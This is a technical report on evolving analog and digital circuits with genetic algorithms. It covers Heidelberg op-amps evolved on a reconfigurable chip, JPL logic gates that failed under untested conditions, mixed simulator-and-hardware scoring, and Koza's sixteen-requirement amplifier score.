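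If a front had too many members, the program kept the circuits whose scores were most spread out from the others. For each score, it sorted the front and measured the gap between each circuit's two neighbors, then added up each circuit's gaps over all the scores. The circuits with the best and worst results on each score got the highest value. To choose parents, the program drew three survivors at random and took the one from the best front. If more than one came from that front, it took the one whose scores had improved most over the last five generations.

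Trefzer decided against ranking the objectives by importance. Ranking would have required choosing thresholds for each problem, and could have prevented evolution from reaching a good design by way of circuits that scored poorly on the main requirement.

Keeping so much variety slowed the search. When Trefzer tried the method on comparators, with three scores, the best runs were as good as those with a single score, but fewer runs reached that quality within 20,000 generations. The method did better on oscillators, which the group had never managed to evolve on this chip with a single score. Six of 100 runs succeeded. Their final populations gave Trefzer a choice of oscillators with frequencies from 57 to 450 kHz, but none of these worked in simulation.

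### Evolved amplifiers against hand-made ones

For comparison, Trefzer configured the chip as two textbook op-amps, one for each type of input transistor, and ran the same tests on them. Each had a differential input stage, which amplifies the difference between two voltages, followed by a simple inverter as a second amplifying stage.

The table shows how many of the 50 runs in each series produced at least one circuit better than the hand-made design on a given number of scores.

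| Scores on which one evolved circuit was better | NMOS runs | PMOS runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 46 | 42 |
| At least 5 | 32 | 15 |
| At least 6 | 18 | 3 |
| At least 7 | 5 | 0 |
| At least 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |

One PMOS run also reached nine if we count scores up to 10% worse than the hand-made design's. No evolved circuit matched its counterpart on all twelve.

Some scores were much easier to beat than others. These are the percentages of circuits in all the final populations that beat the hand-made design:

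| Score | NMOS circuits | PMOS circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic distortion | 58.9% | 68.9% |
| Phase shift | 23.6% | 21.1% |
| Settling time | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| Slew rate | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Offset | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Signal strength | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Distance from the supply voltage, random order | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Number of transistors | 0.7% | 0.9% |

More than half of the circuits beat a textbook amplifier on distortion, but a circuit that amplifies nothing can do that easily. The follower tests call for an output that copies the input, and a circuit that passes a weak copy of its input straight through has little distortion or phase shift and settles quickly. Trefzer thought that the populations probably contained many such circuits. They would fail tests 1 and 5 badly, but an excellent score on one objective is enough to stay on the Pareto front. A poor amplifier can therefore beat the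 textbook one on several scores, so which scores a circuit beats matters as well as how many.

### Which amplifiers worked outside the chip

For each run, Trefzer simulated the circuit that compared best with the hand-made design, using the same tests. With the switch resistances included, 23 of the 50 NMOS circuits came within 10% of the hand-made design on at least one score, and 10 did so on at least six. The PMOS figures were 23 and 11. With plain transistors alone, only seven circuits in each series came within 10% on at least one score, and five NMOS and four PMOS circuits did so on at least six.

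The amplifiers did better than the oscillators, and a few worked without the chip's switches. But most of the amplifiers that scored best on the chip matched the reference design in very few respects when they were run off the chip.

He then simulated the best amplifier of each type to measure the properties an engineer would look up on a data sheet, including several the program had never scored.

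| Property | Evolved NMOS | Evolved PMOS | Hand-made NMOS | Hand-made PMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without feedback | 37 dB | 29 dB | 57 dB | 65 dB |
| Output range | 2.2 V | 2.8 V | 4.8 V | 4.8 V |
| Frequency at which gain falls to one | 8 MHz | 6 MHz | 77 MHz | 33 MHz |
| Phase margin | 91° | 92° | 50° | 50° |
| Slew rate, rising | 40 V/µs | 15 V/µs | 100 V/µs | 25 V/µs |
| Settling time | 0.4 µs | 0.3 µs | 0.2 µs | 0.2 µs |
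| Offset | 40 mV | 80 mV | 28 mV | 20 mV |
| Common-mode rejection | 56 dB | 45 dB | Over 50 dB | Over 40 dB |

The evolved amplifiers fall furthest short in gain. The hand-made NMOS amplifier multiplies its input by about 700, and the evolved one by about 70. For the PMOS pair, the figures are roughly 1,800 and 28.

### Why gain stayed low

None of the twelve scores measured gain directly. Engineers usually measure gain with accurate resistors in the feedback path or with an AC analysis, but the chip had no fixed resistors, no lossless feedback and no way to perform an AC analysis. The same limits ruled out measuring common-mode rejection, how well an amplifier suppresses a voltage that appears on both inputs.

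The tests without feedback favored gain indirectly, because an amplifier with more gain reaches the supply voltage sooner as its inputs move apart. But the test voltages were about 50 mV apart. An amplifier with a gain of 100 swings its output by 5 V over one step, so raising the gain from 100 to 1,000 would change only about one reading in each sweep of 100. Selection for gain therefore had to weaken at around 40 dB (a gain of 100), close to the gain of the better of the two evolved amplifiers. Smaller steps near the switching point, which the group had used for comparators, would have helped, though the measuring system's accuracy of about 20 mV would have set a new limit.

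Trefzer redrew and analyzed the circuit diagrams of two amplifiers. He could recognize something like a differential input stage in them, but no second amplifying stage, probably, he thought, because the circuits had not been scored on gain. He called the input stage a rediscovery of a human design, although the fixed pair of equal input transistors had given the program a good start toward it.

The score for phase shift may also have kept the gain low, because it rewarded a small shift and every amplifying stage adds delay. The evolved amplifiers' phase margins of 91° and 92° are well above the hand-made amplifier's 50°, but they are about what a single stage gives, since one stage of the simple kind described earlier can shift the phase by at most 90°. Trefzer suggested that allowing more phase shift might have been better. A second stage would then have been penalized less while evolution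 was still adjusting it.

Common-mode rejection was good even though it was not scored, perhaps because a differential pair provides some of it automatically. The scores also omitted noise, power consumption and supply voltage, and the program did not deliberately vary the temperature. Counting transistors is a poor substitute for measuring power, because one wide transistor can draw more current than several narrow ones.

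Each op-amp run took about 12 hours on the chip. A comparator run took a little over three hours on the chip and 23 hours in a simplified simulation of it, and simulating the op-amp tests would have required slow transient analyses for most of the scores. Simulation could have supplied the missing gain measurement, but its slowness explains why the group preferred hardware. Trefzer instead proposed a new chip whose test fixture would include resistors, capacitors and reference voltages, so that a program could measure gain on the chip itself.

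## Logic gates evolved at JPL that failed with other transitions, loads and speeds

Most of the Heidelberg circuits depended on the chip they had evolved on. The group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted evolved gates that a factory could make as fixed silicon, where nobody can correct a fault afterward. In their 2004 article, Stoica and colleagues distinguish design for experimentation, which only has to show that evolution can find a circuit with the right function, from design for implementation, which has to produce a circuit that still works once it is manufactured, connected to other circuits and used at various speeds. They had noticed that evolved circuits, their own and others', did not normally work outside the conditions of the run, and they give three logic gates as examples.

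### An OR gate that was slow to switch off

An OR gate's output is high unless both inputs are low. During evolution, the program applied each of the four input combinations once, in the order 00, 10, 01, 11. A correct output goes high at the second combination and stays there, so the test required the output to rise once and never to fall. A circuit could therefore score well with almost no means of lowering its output.

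When the JPL group later tested all the input changes that should switch the output, the output fell very slowly. They do not trace the cause through the circuit, but a slow fall generally means that the charge on the output has only a high-resistance path to ground. If a gate charges 1 pF at its output through a transistor with a resistance of 10 kΩ and discharges it through 10 MΩ, the time constant is 10 ns for a rise and 10 µs for a fall.

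The gate came from the group's earlier work on polymorphic gates, single circuits whose logic function changes with temperature, supply voltage or a control signal. In *Polymorphic Electronics*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen describe one that acts as an AND gate at 27 °C and an OR gate at 125 °C. They already called it slow, and explained that they had scored it on logic levels alone. They remarked that evolution will not produce a quality that the experimenters want but have not specified.

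Their remedy was to test seven input cases in a row:

| Inputs | 00 | 10 | 00 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct OR output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This sequence includes all three ways for the output to rise and all three ways for it to fall. It also lengthens the transient analysis from four intervals to seven.

Two inputs can change from one combination to another in 12 ways, six of which should leave an OR gate's output unchanged. A change from 10 to 01, for example, should keep the output high, but it may dip briefly if one input takes effect before the other. Testing all 12 changes in one run takes 13 intervals. A four-input OR gate needs 31 intervals to cover the changes that switch its output, and 241 to cover every change.

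Evolved circuits do produce brief false pulses of this kind. In *REPOMO32*, Sekanina, Ruzicka and colleagues describe two circuits they evolved on a reconfigurable chip at Brno University of Technology. With a 3.3 V supply, each circuit's output shows whether an odd number of its three inputs are high, and with a 5 V supply it shows whether most of them are. Both circuits had perfect scores because the program checked only the output value for each input combination, not false pulses. Measurements on the chip showed that one circuit produced more false pulses than the other.

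### An AND gate that could not drive a copy of itself

In the second JPL example, an AND gate gave good output levels while it drove a fixed capacitor. When the experimenters replaced the capacitor with a copy of the gate, the steady output level dropped.

The reason is that the evolved AND gate's inputs were connected to the drains and sources of MOS transistors, the terminals at the two ends of the channel that carries current. Whatever drove those inputs therefore had to supply current for as long as the signal lasted. A MOS transistor's control terminal, also called its gate, is by contrast insulated and draws practically no steady current.

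The fixed capacitor could not reveal this because a capacitor draws current only while its voltage is changing, so even a weak output reaches its full level given enough time. In a hypothetical example, the gate's high output behaves like a 3.3 V source behind a 20 kΩ resistor, and each of its inputs draws as much current as a 40 kΩ resistor to ground.

| Load on the output | Steady high level |
|---|---|
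| A capacitor | 3.3 V |
| One copy of the gate | 2.2 V |
| Two copies of the gate | 1.65 V |

With two copies attached, the output sits halfway between the supply and ground, so the next gates cannot reliably read it as high or low.

Stoica and colleagues used two remedies. One was to include a copy of the candidate circuit in the test fixture. This tests the strength of the output and the demands of the input together, and the experimenter does not have to guess how much current an unknown circuit's inputs will draw. But it doubles the number of transistors to simulate.

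The other remedy was to let the program connect inputs only to control terminals. This cut the time needed to evolve gates that could drive one another by a factor of almost ten. The rule, which came from engineering knowledge, replaced a test, and the program no longer evaluated circuits whose inputs drew steady current. It excludes some sound designs, since certain compact XOR gates feed their inputs to drains and sources. It also does not strengthen the output. A weak output can hold many control terminals at the right voltage but takes a long time to charge them, so the program still has to test speed.

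Dunlap (2024), in *Polymorphic Circuits*, found the same structure, with inputs that directly drive the output, in a gate from new evolutionary runs and in a JPL gate that switches between OR, XOR and AND. Dunlap warns that such an input must be able to supply the current the output needs. Ruzicka, in *New Polymorphic NAND/XOR Gate*, lists weak output levels, low input impedance and higher power consumption as problems of nearly all the polymorphic gates published by then, most of which came from JPL. Ruzicka also simulated some of these gates, got results that were "not very satisfactory", and suspected that the gates depended too much on one manufacturing process.

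### A NAND gate that needed fast signals

The NAND gate described at the start of this report worked when its inputs changed within microseconds but failed when they changed over seconds. Stoica and colleagues attribute such failures to stored charge. Several circuits they had evolved worked only if the inputs switched before the charge drained away.

A transistor's control terminal and the wires attached to it form a small capacitor. If an input combination leaves that part of the circuit with no conducting path to the supply or to ground, it keeps its previous voltage for a while. The voltage then changes at a rate of

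dV/dt = I / C

where I is the leakage current and C the capacitance. With a leakage of 10 fA and a capacitance of 10 fF, the rate is 1 V per second. In a test lasting 5 µs the voltage moves by 5 µV, which no score would register. After three seconds it has moved by 3 V, and a stored high level has become a low one.

A physical copy of the gate might fail later than the simulated one, but it would still lose its charge eventually. By default, SPICE adds a conductance of 10⁻¹² siemens across each semiconductor junction to help Newton's method converge. One such conductance discharges 10 fF with a time constant of 10 ms, which is faster than the leakage in this example.

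Conversely, evolution produces slow gates when the tests use only slow signals, according to Stoica and colleagues. They recommend covering both timescales in one transient analysis, with a run long enough for stored charge to leak away and time steps short enough to measure how quickly the gate switches. This takes a lot of computation, since a 1.5-second run at 100 steps per millisecond would have 150,000 time points.

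Adding an operating-point analysis at each of the four input combinations would take little compute. The analysis ignores capacitors, so stored charge could not hide a wrong output. Used alone, it would have the same weakness as the Stanford DC sweeps.

Dunlap found a related effect while analyzing the timing of evolved polymorphic gates. One circuit performed different logic functions depending on whether its output was read at 5 kHz, 500 kHz or 5 MHz. For some input combinations, the output moved toward its final value so slowly that it was still on the wrong side of the threshold when read at a high rate. Dunlap named this "time-based polymorphism" and proposed using it to hide a function inside a chip. In an ordinary logic gate it would be a defect, and a scoring test that always read the output at the same rate would not reveal it.

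### Mixing simulators, chips and analyses

The OR, AND and NAND gates failed because the program had never run the relevant test. JPL's circuits could also fail because the same test gave different results in simulation and in hardware. *Mixtrinsic Evolution* (Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, 2000) demonstrated this with an AND gate on one cell of an FPTA, using populations of 30 for 30 generations.

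| How the program scored candidates | Runs | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | About 20 | The highest-scoring circuit in their example failed on the chip, while another good circuit worked |
| On the chip | About 20 | The example circuit worked on the chip and failed in the simulator |
| In both, with the two scores averaged | 5 | The best six circuits behaved similarly in both |
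| In one or the other, chosen at random | 5 | The best six circuits behaved similarly in both |

The paper gives examples of circuits that evolved on one platform and failed on the other, but it does not say how many of the roughly 40 single-platform runs produced one. Possible causes include simplified transistor models and charge that one candidate leaves on the chip for the next. Some circuits did well in the rapid sequence of tests during a run but worse when the researchers tested them alone.

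Averaging lets a high score on one platform make up for a low score on the other, which Thompson and Layzell's lowest-score rule prevents. Random assignment tests each candidate on either the simulator or the chip, with equal probability in each generation. A line of descent that works only in the simulator therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding the chip for five generations in a row. Random assignment takes half as many evaluations as scoring every candidate on both platforms, but the winner of the last generation may have been assigned to the only platform where it works, so it needs a final test on both.

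The group also tried rewarding circuits for performing differently on the chip and in the simulator, for example by dividing the hardware score by the simulator score. In preliminary runs, this produced circuits that worked on the chip but not in the simulator. The same transistors and switches could therefore give portable or unportable circuits, depending on the scoring formula.

Scoring a circuit both in a simulator and on the chip does not add test conditions. The AND-gate experiments used the same kind of input signal throughout, with high levels that lasted 5 ms, so a gate that failed with much slower signals could have passed on both platforms. Stoica and colleagues thought the main benefit was that once a circuit behaves the same way on both, simulating it under new conditions is a more credible guide to the hardware.

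By 2004 they were using "mixtrinsic" more broadly, for any scheme that scores candidates with a mixture of models, platforms or analyses. Mixing transistor models makes it harder for a circuit to rely on an error in one of them. Running the same model at two timescales, as in the remedy for the NAND gate, tests a behavior that the score previously left out.

A mixture can also save time if the program tests most candidates with a simple model and only some with a detailed one. At the extreme, the program uses only the simple model during the run, and the experimenter checks the winners with the detailed one. The JPL group did this with their logic gates and found the simple model accurate enough, but they did not expect it to be accurate enough for circuits at the limits of performance.

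Žaloudek and Sekanina, in *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*, took the idea much further. Their simulator treats transistors as switches and recognizes only six signal values, such as "strong 1" and "weak 0". On one problem it ran about 209 times faster than SPICE. They also let only input signals reach the transistors' control terminals, and kept those signals away from drains and sources. They then checked the winning circuits in SPICE at several timescales and loads.

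One of their tasks was a gate that performs NAND or NOR according to a third logic input. All 100 runs reached a perfect score, but only 33 of the winners worked in SPICE. Another 55 were wrong for one of the eight input combinations, and the rest were wrong for two or more. The approach may still have saved computing time. If three runs yield one working gate and each run is about 200 times faster, each working gate takes roughly 70 times less computing time, leaving aside the final checks. The advantage shrank on harder problems. For a one-bit adder with up to 30 transistors, 17 of 20 runs reached a perfect score and four of the winners passed in SPICE, but none passed in SPICE when the limit was 23 transistors or fewer.

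### The NAND/NOR gate that reached silicon

The JPL group applied several of their remedies to a six-transistor polymorphic gate that acts as NOR with a 1.8 V supply and as NAND with a 3.3 V supply. They knew of no conventional design that changed function in this way. The group had the gate made in a 0.5 µm process. *Silicon validation of evolution-designed circuits* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2003) was the first report of circuits evolved in simulation and then made in silicon, and the 2004 article describes the NAND/NOR gate in detail.

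The program scored every candidate on all the input changes that should switch the output. It connected inputs only to control terminals and ran the transient analysis for 1.5 seconds, with a 40 pF capacitor as the load. Each candidate had to work at both supply voltages, but only at their nominal values and at one temperature. After the run, the researchers tested the winner under a wider range of conditions.

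| Behavior | Part of the score? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All input changes that switch the output | Yes | Correct in simulation and in silicon |
| Operation at 1 kHz with a 40 pF load | Yes | Correct |
| Driving a copy of itself | No | Correct |
| Operation at 1 MHz with a 1 pF load | No | Correct |
| Supply voltage 10% above or below nominal | No | Correct |
| Temperatures of −20 °C and 200 °C | No | Correct |
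| A more detailed transistor model | No | Correct |
| Another 0.5 µm manufacturing process | No | Correct |

Every unscored behavior in the table turned out well. Tech Briefs lists the temperature and supply tests among the simulations, so those results are weaker evidence about the physical chip than the input-change tests, which the group repeated in silicon.

The thousandfold increase in speed is less surprising than it sounds. If switching time is proportional to the capacitance of the load, a load 40 times lighter allows a signal 40 times faster, or 40 kHz. The remaining factor of 25 means that the gate was already much faster than its 1 kHz test required. Still, a gate has to be fairly strong to drive 40 pF, which is far more than a few neighboring gates would present.

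Temperature affects a logic gate less than the amplifiers and timing circuits described earlier, because the gate's output only has to be clearly high or clearly low. Warming a MOS transistor from 27 to 200 °C typically lowers its switching voltage by a few tenths of a volt and roughly halves its current when fully on, but a gate with plenty of spare speed can tolerate both changes.

The long transient run may also have helped the gates work at high temperatures. If leakage doubles every 10 °C, it increases more than 100,000-fold between 27 and 200 °C, so a gate that could hold a stored charge for a second at room temperature would lose it within about 10 µs at 200 °C. Evolution with a 1.5-second test had already tended to eliminate gates that relied on stored charge.

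This was not guaranteed, because the same group had used the same kinds of transistors to evolve gates that changed from AND to OR as they warmed up. Stoica and colleagues report that most, but not all, of the circuits they evolved with partial testing worked from −20 to 200 °C and with 10% changes in supply voltage. Testing the finished circuits was enough to find the exceptions, while scoring every candidate at three temperatures and three values of each supply voltage would have required nine times as many simulations.

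Tech Briefs reports that between 1.8 and 3.3 V the NAND/NOR gate's function is intermediate between NAND and NOR and its noise margin is reduced, so a smaller disturbance at an input can cause an error. A supply that rises gradually to 3.3 V at switch-on passes through that range. The gate's peak current was about ten times that of a conventional NOR gate. That figure may be for another version of the gate, because the circuit diagram in Tech Briefs has ten transistors instead of six.

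The gate's logic levels restrict what it can be connected to. Ruzicka, Sekanina and Prokop point out in *Physical Demonstration of Polymorphic Self-checking Circuits* that it represents a logical 1 by 1.8 V at both supply voltages. An ordinary gate on a 3.3 V supply switches at around 1.65 V, half the supply voltage, which would leave a margin of only about 0.15 V. Testing the gate by having it drive a copy of itself could not reveal this problem, because the copy also uses 1.8 V for a logical 1.

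Ruzicka and colleagues also note that the 2004 article does not give detailed electrical characteristics, such as power consumption and maximum frequency. They designed their own NAND/NOR gate with eight transistors, had it made in an older 0.7 µm process, and measured it. Its logical 1 follows the supply voltage, so ordinary gates on the same supply can read it. It acts as NOR when the supply is below 3.7 V and as NAND when it is above 3.9 V. Its maximum frequency is 38.6 MHz at 3.3 V and 56.2 MHz at 5 V. They also measured the gate at supply voltages in between and found that the output may oscillate near 3.9 V.

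## A 40 dB amplifier scored on sixteen requirements

JPL's group widened its tests to cover more of what a logic gate must do. In 2004 John Koza's group at Stanford tried something similar for an amplifier, combining sixteen requirements in one score. *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* describes this as work in progress toward evolving commercial-quality amplifiers.

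Earlier work by this group and others rarely scored evolved analog circuits on as many as four properties. The group had scored its 1990s amplifiers on gain, bias and distortion, and a later one on layout area as well. A commercial data sheet typically specifies more than a dozen properties.

Their model was the LM124, a well-known op-amp with a gain of 100 dB. Trent McConaghy, formerly of the design-software company Analog Design Automation, had suggested the problem. The two runs they reported aimed for only 40 dB, a gain of 100 instead of 100,000. Their earlier runs had usually begun with a single wire, but every candidate in these two contained a four-transistor differential pair as its input stage, and the rest of the circuit evolved.

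### What the sixteen elements guard against

| Fault | Elements of the score |
|---|---|
| Little or no amplification | Reaching 10 dB of gain; gain without feedback in the non-inverting connection; the same in the inverting connection; gain ratio |
| Distortion | Direction cosine; output swing; direction cosine in the output-swing test |
| Instability | Phase margin in each connection |
| Slowness | Frequency at which gain falls to one, in each connection (target 900 kHz) |
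| Wrong bias | Offset voltage; bias current |
| Weak load driving | Output with two different load resistances |
| Mishandled inputs | Correct inversion when the two inputs change places |
| Wasted power | Supply current |

Output swing is the range of voltages the output can reach. Offset voltage is the error that remains when both inputs are equal, and bias current is the small steady current each input draws. The 900 kHz target is less demanding than it sounds, because if an amplifier's gain of 100 falls in inverse proportion to frequency and reaches one at 900 kHz, the amplifier has its full gain only up to about 9 kHz.

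Most of the elements come from commercial data sheets, but the researchers added the direction cosine themselves because most early evolved candidates do not amplify at all, whereas nearly all of a human designer's candidates amplify to some degree.

### Five test fixtures

One test fixture had usually been enough for the earlier scores. The new score needed five, and each added simulation time.

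| Fixture | Arrangement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small signal, non-inverting connection | Gain, bandwidth and phase margin |
| 2 | The same, with the two inputs exchanged | Gain, bandwidth and phase margin |
| 3 | No signal, with a 1 MΩ resistor from the inverting input to ground | Bias current |
| 4 | No signal, with a wire as the feedback path | Offset voltage |
| 5 | Two signals, at 5 Hz and 3 Hz | Reaching 10 dB, output with two loads, direction cosine, gain ratio, offset voltage, output swing and its direction cosine |

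The first two fixtures together also check the inversion. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004), a talk on the same project, describes results from both frequency sweeps and the time domain, so the score did not depend on a single kind of analysis.

The first fixture contains a 1 MΩ feedback resistor and a 100-farad capacitor, an enormous value that is easy to use in a simulator. Engineers commonly use such a pair to measure an amplifier's gain without feedback. The resistor feeds the steady output voltage back to the input, which stabilizes the operating point. At 1 Hz the capacitor has an impedance of less than 2 mΩ, so it diverts almost all of the signal that would otherwise return through the resistor.

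The fifth fixture includes blocks that subtract, multiply, integrate and divide voltages, so SPICE computes the direction cosine and gain ratio used in scoring as it simulates the amplifier.

### Why a plain wire scores well

Koza and colleagues use a plain wire to illustrate a problem with combining so many results into one score. If the score gives equal weight to gain, bias and distortion, the wire immediately does very well. Its output is an exact copy of its input, so it adds no bias or distortion and fails only on gain.

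In this invented example, each penalty runs from 0 to 100 and a lower total is better:

| Candidate | Gain penalty | Bias penalty | Distortion penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wire | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Crude one-transistor stage with 10 dB of gain | 75 | 60 | 40 | 175 |
| Good 40 dB amplifier | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The good amplifier has by far the best score, but evolution is unlikely to get there from a wire in one step. It would probably have to pass through something like the crude stage, which scores worse than the wire. Almost any single change to the wire worsens its score, so the wire is a local optimum, a design that beats all its close variants even though much better designs exist.

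Adding requirements can make it harder for evolution to escape the local optimum of a plain wire from input to output. A wire draws no supply current, has no offset voltage and does not delay the signal, so it also scores well on several of the added requirements. Trefzer's op-amp runs at Heidelberg had a similar problem with circuits that just copied their input.

### Rewarding the first 10 dB

Koza and colleagues dealt with the wire by heavily rewarding any circuit that reached 10 dB of gain. That is a gain of about 3.2, which even one badly used transistor can provide. In the example above, a penalty of 300 for failing to reach 10 dB would raise the wire's total to 400 and leave the crude stage at 175. Selection would then favor the crude stage, and evolution could improve its bias and distortion.

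This fix requires the experimenter to know which requirement matters most, which is easy for an amplifier. Ranking the others was harder because nobody knew how many nanoamperes of bias current were worth a degree of phase margin.

### A common worst case and thresholds

For the remaining elements, the researchers estimated the worst likely result and scaled each penalty so that this result received a penalty of 30,000. The number was arbitrary, but using the same one throughout prevented an element from dominating the total just because its unit was small.

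The experimenter still judges how much each requirement matters, but now does so by estimating its worst case. Suppose penalties grow in proportion to the error, and a circuit draws 27 mA too much supply current. The penalty is 270 if the experimenter expects a worst case of 3 A too much, and 9,000 if the expected worst case is 90 mA too much. Selection against the extra current is more than 30 times as strong in the second case, although the circuit and the nominal weight are the same.

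For most requirements, Koza and colleagues also gave no extra credit for exceeding the target. An amplifier whose gain falls to one at 900 kHz and another whose gain falls to one at 5 MHz both get a penalty of zero for bandwidth. Selection therefore doesn't favor circuits that sacrifice other requirements for the extra bandwidth, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide how much to reward it.

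These thresholds applied to phase margin, bandwidth, inversion and requirements with a single target value, such as offset voltage. The gain ratio and the two direction cosines compare whole waveforms. A satisfactory amplifier can still have some error on these measures, so those errors continued to count.

### The direction cosine

The direction cosine measures whether two signals have the same shape, whatever their sizes. If d(t) is the difference between the amplifier's inputs and g(t) is its output, then

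direction cosine = ∫ d(t) g(t) dt / ( √∫ d(t)² dt × √∫ g(t)² dt )

It is 1 if the output is an exact enlarged copy of the input difference, 0 if the two are unrelated in this sense, and −1 if the output is an upside-down copy.

A sum over four instants can replace each integral in a simple example. If the input difference is 10, 20, −10 and −20 µV, an ideal 40 dB amplifier outputs 1, 2, −1 and −2 mV, while a circuit that clips at 1 mV outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1 mV. The products of the input and the clipped output add up to 10 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 60. The square roots of the summed squares are √1,000 ≈ 31.6 for the input and √4 = 2 for the clipped output, so the direction cosine is 60 / 63.2 ≈ 0.95.

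The gain ratio adds the missing information about size. It is the second square root, the one for the output, divided by its value for an ideal output.

| Circuit | Output (mV) | Direction cosine | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal amplifier | 1, 2, −1, −2 | 1 | 1 |
| No amplification | 0.01, 0.02, −0.01, −0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Clipped at 1 mV | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Steady error of 1 mV | 2, 3, 0, −1 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
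| Ideal but upside down | −1, −2, 1, 2 | −1 | 1 |

The fifth fixture's two frequencies make this element more useful, because a circuit has to respond to both inputs to get a direction cosine close to 1. A wire from one input to the output copies the 5 Hz signal and ignores the 3 Hz one, so it does not reproduce their difference. Over a full second, with signals of equal size, its direction cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

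The direction cosine is not very sensitive to distortion, however. If an output contains an unwanted harmonic one tenth the size of the wanted signal, its direction cosine is still 0.995. An audio engineer would reject an amplifier with 10% distortion, but its direction cosine would be only half a percent below the ideal. A steep penalty for values just below 1 could compensate for this.

The test signals were also small and slow. The diagram of the fifth fixture labels both sources as 10 µV, which a 40 dB amplifier turns into 1 mV. The output-swing test presumably used larger inputs, but none of the sixteen elements measures slew rate, so an amplifier could meet them all and still distort large, fast signals.

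### From generation 0 to generation 120

The group divides its first run into four phases, the first of which lasted only through generation 1. By then the best circuits had at least 10 dB of gain and behaved broadly like amplifiers, with acceptable phase margin, bandwidth and inversion. The hard-wired differential pair must have helped, because the circuits did not have to evolve a way to compare two inputs.

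The second phase established a basic topology. At generation 17, a circuit linked the differential pair, one more transistor, a resistor, the positive supply and the output, and those connections lasted for the rest of the run. The penalties for the remaining elements had fallen a long way, but none had reached zero.

Evolution then met the single-value requirements a few at a time, in the third phase:

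- Between generations 18 and 29, it added a current mirror, a pair of transistors that copies a current from one part of a circuit to another. The mirror helped to correct the gain ratio and output swing, and later disappeared.
- Between generations 30 and 73, a new current source enabled the amplifier to drive both test loads.
- At generation 104, a second current source brought the bias current under its limit.
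- At generation 113, a different current mirror replaced a transistor, which corrected the offset voltage.

The last phase reduced the errors that remained. The best circuit, from generation 120, met every specification except supply current. It drew 30 mA.

That is a large miss by commercial standards. Texas Instruments' *LMx24-N, LM2902-N Low-Power, Quad-Operational Amplifiers* (2000), the data sheet for the LM124 family, gives a maximum supply current of 3 mA at 30 V for a chip with four amplifiers. The evolved circuit also ran on 30 V (±15 V) and drew about 40 times as much current per amplifier.

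A single resistor may account for most of the current. The circuit diagram gives 521 Ω for R1, the resistor in the topology from generation 17. If R1 connects the +15 V supply to an output resting near 0 V, it carries about 29 mA. A larger resistor would reduce the current but might leave the output too weak to drive its loads, which could explain why the fault lasted so long.

The researchers repeated the run with what they considered a more realistic worst case for supply current. The best circuit in the second run met every specification except bias current, which was 112 nA against a limit of 80 nA. Correcting the scale for supply current may have shifted the failure to bias current, but the difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one run with each scale.

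The second miss, a bias current of 112 nA against a limit of 80 nA, matters less. With a source resistance of 10 kΩ, that current shifts the input by 1.12 mV, compared with 0.8 mV at the limit. Texas Instruments specifies a maximum of 80 nA at 25 °C for the high-grade LM224A but 150 nA for the ordinary LM124-N, and the evolved circuit would have met the 150 nA limit.

Together, the runs are good evidence that evolution can satisfy many requirements at once, including phase margin, which the earlier Stanford scores omitted. They do not show that it could do so at 100 dB. Koza and colleagues noted in their talk that offset voltage, supply current, bias current and the direction cosine become harder to get right as gain increases.

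### Properties missing from the score

The LM124A's data sheet shows how much a commercial specification still included that the score did not:

| Property | Texas Instruments' limit for the LM124A | Among the sixteen elements? |
|---|---|---|
| Offset voltage at 25 °C | At most 2 mV | Yes |
| Change in offset with temperature | At most 20 µV per °C | No |
| Bias current at 25 °C | At most 50 nA | Yes |
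| Bias current over the full temperature range | At most 100 nA | No |
| Common-mode rejection | At least 70 dB | No |
| Rejection of changes in supply voltage | At least 65 dB | No |
| Input voltage range at 25 °C | From 0 V to 1.5 V below the supply | No |

The data sheet's table of electrical characteristics does not specify noise or slew rate either, so a score that copied every line of it would still not have measured them. The sixteen elements also omitted the stray resistance and capacitance that a physical layout adds, as well as layout area, which the group had scored for its earlier amplifier.

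Temperature is probably the most important omission. Drift matters less at a gain of 100 than in the group's 60 dB and 96 dB amplifiers, provided the differential pair stays well balanced. But if evolution added components that upset the balance, and the full 2 mV per °C remained at the input, warming the circuit by 75 °C would push the output to a 15 V supply.

The amplifier from the first run could heat itself by that much. If its 30 mA flows across the full 30 V, it produces 0.9 W of heat. Texas Instruments lists a temperature rise of 88 °C per watt for the LM124's packages, so in one of them the chip would warm from 27 °C to about 106 °C.

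Thresholds add to the risk because the score doesn't reward a safety margin once a circuit meets a requirement at the test temperature. A circuit with a bias current of 79 nA gets the same zero penalty as one with 20 nA, although a small change in temperature could put the first over the limit.

### The cost of testing corners

Koza and colleagues point out that a real circuit might have to work from −40 to +105 °C, at 90% or 110% of its nominal supply voltage, and with a component at 75% or 125% of its nominal value. The only corners included in their score were two load resistances.

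All other kinds of corner multiply the number of simulations. With two extreme values for each of N conditions, a program must test 2ᴺ combinations. Including the nominal value raises this to 3ᴺ, so three temperatures, three supply voltages and three component values require 27 tests instead of one.

The table roughly estimates the time a run would take. It assumes that running all five fixtures once takes one second per candidate, and that a run tests 70 million candidates, about as many as the 1996 amplifier needed. It also assumes that all 1,000 processors in the group's computer work at once.

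| Conditions tested | Tests per candidate | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 1 | 19 hours |
| Three temperatures | 3 | 2.4 days |
| Three temperatures and three supply voltages | 9 | 7.3 days |
| The same, with three component values | 27 | 22 days |

The group's runs in those years took 3.4 days on average, and the longest took 28.8 days. On these assumptions, the group could barely have completed one run with the full set of corners, and finding good scales for sixteen penalties may take several runs.

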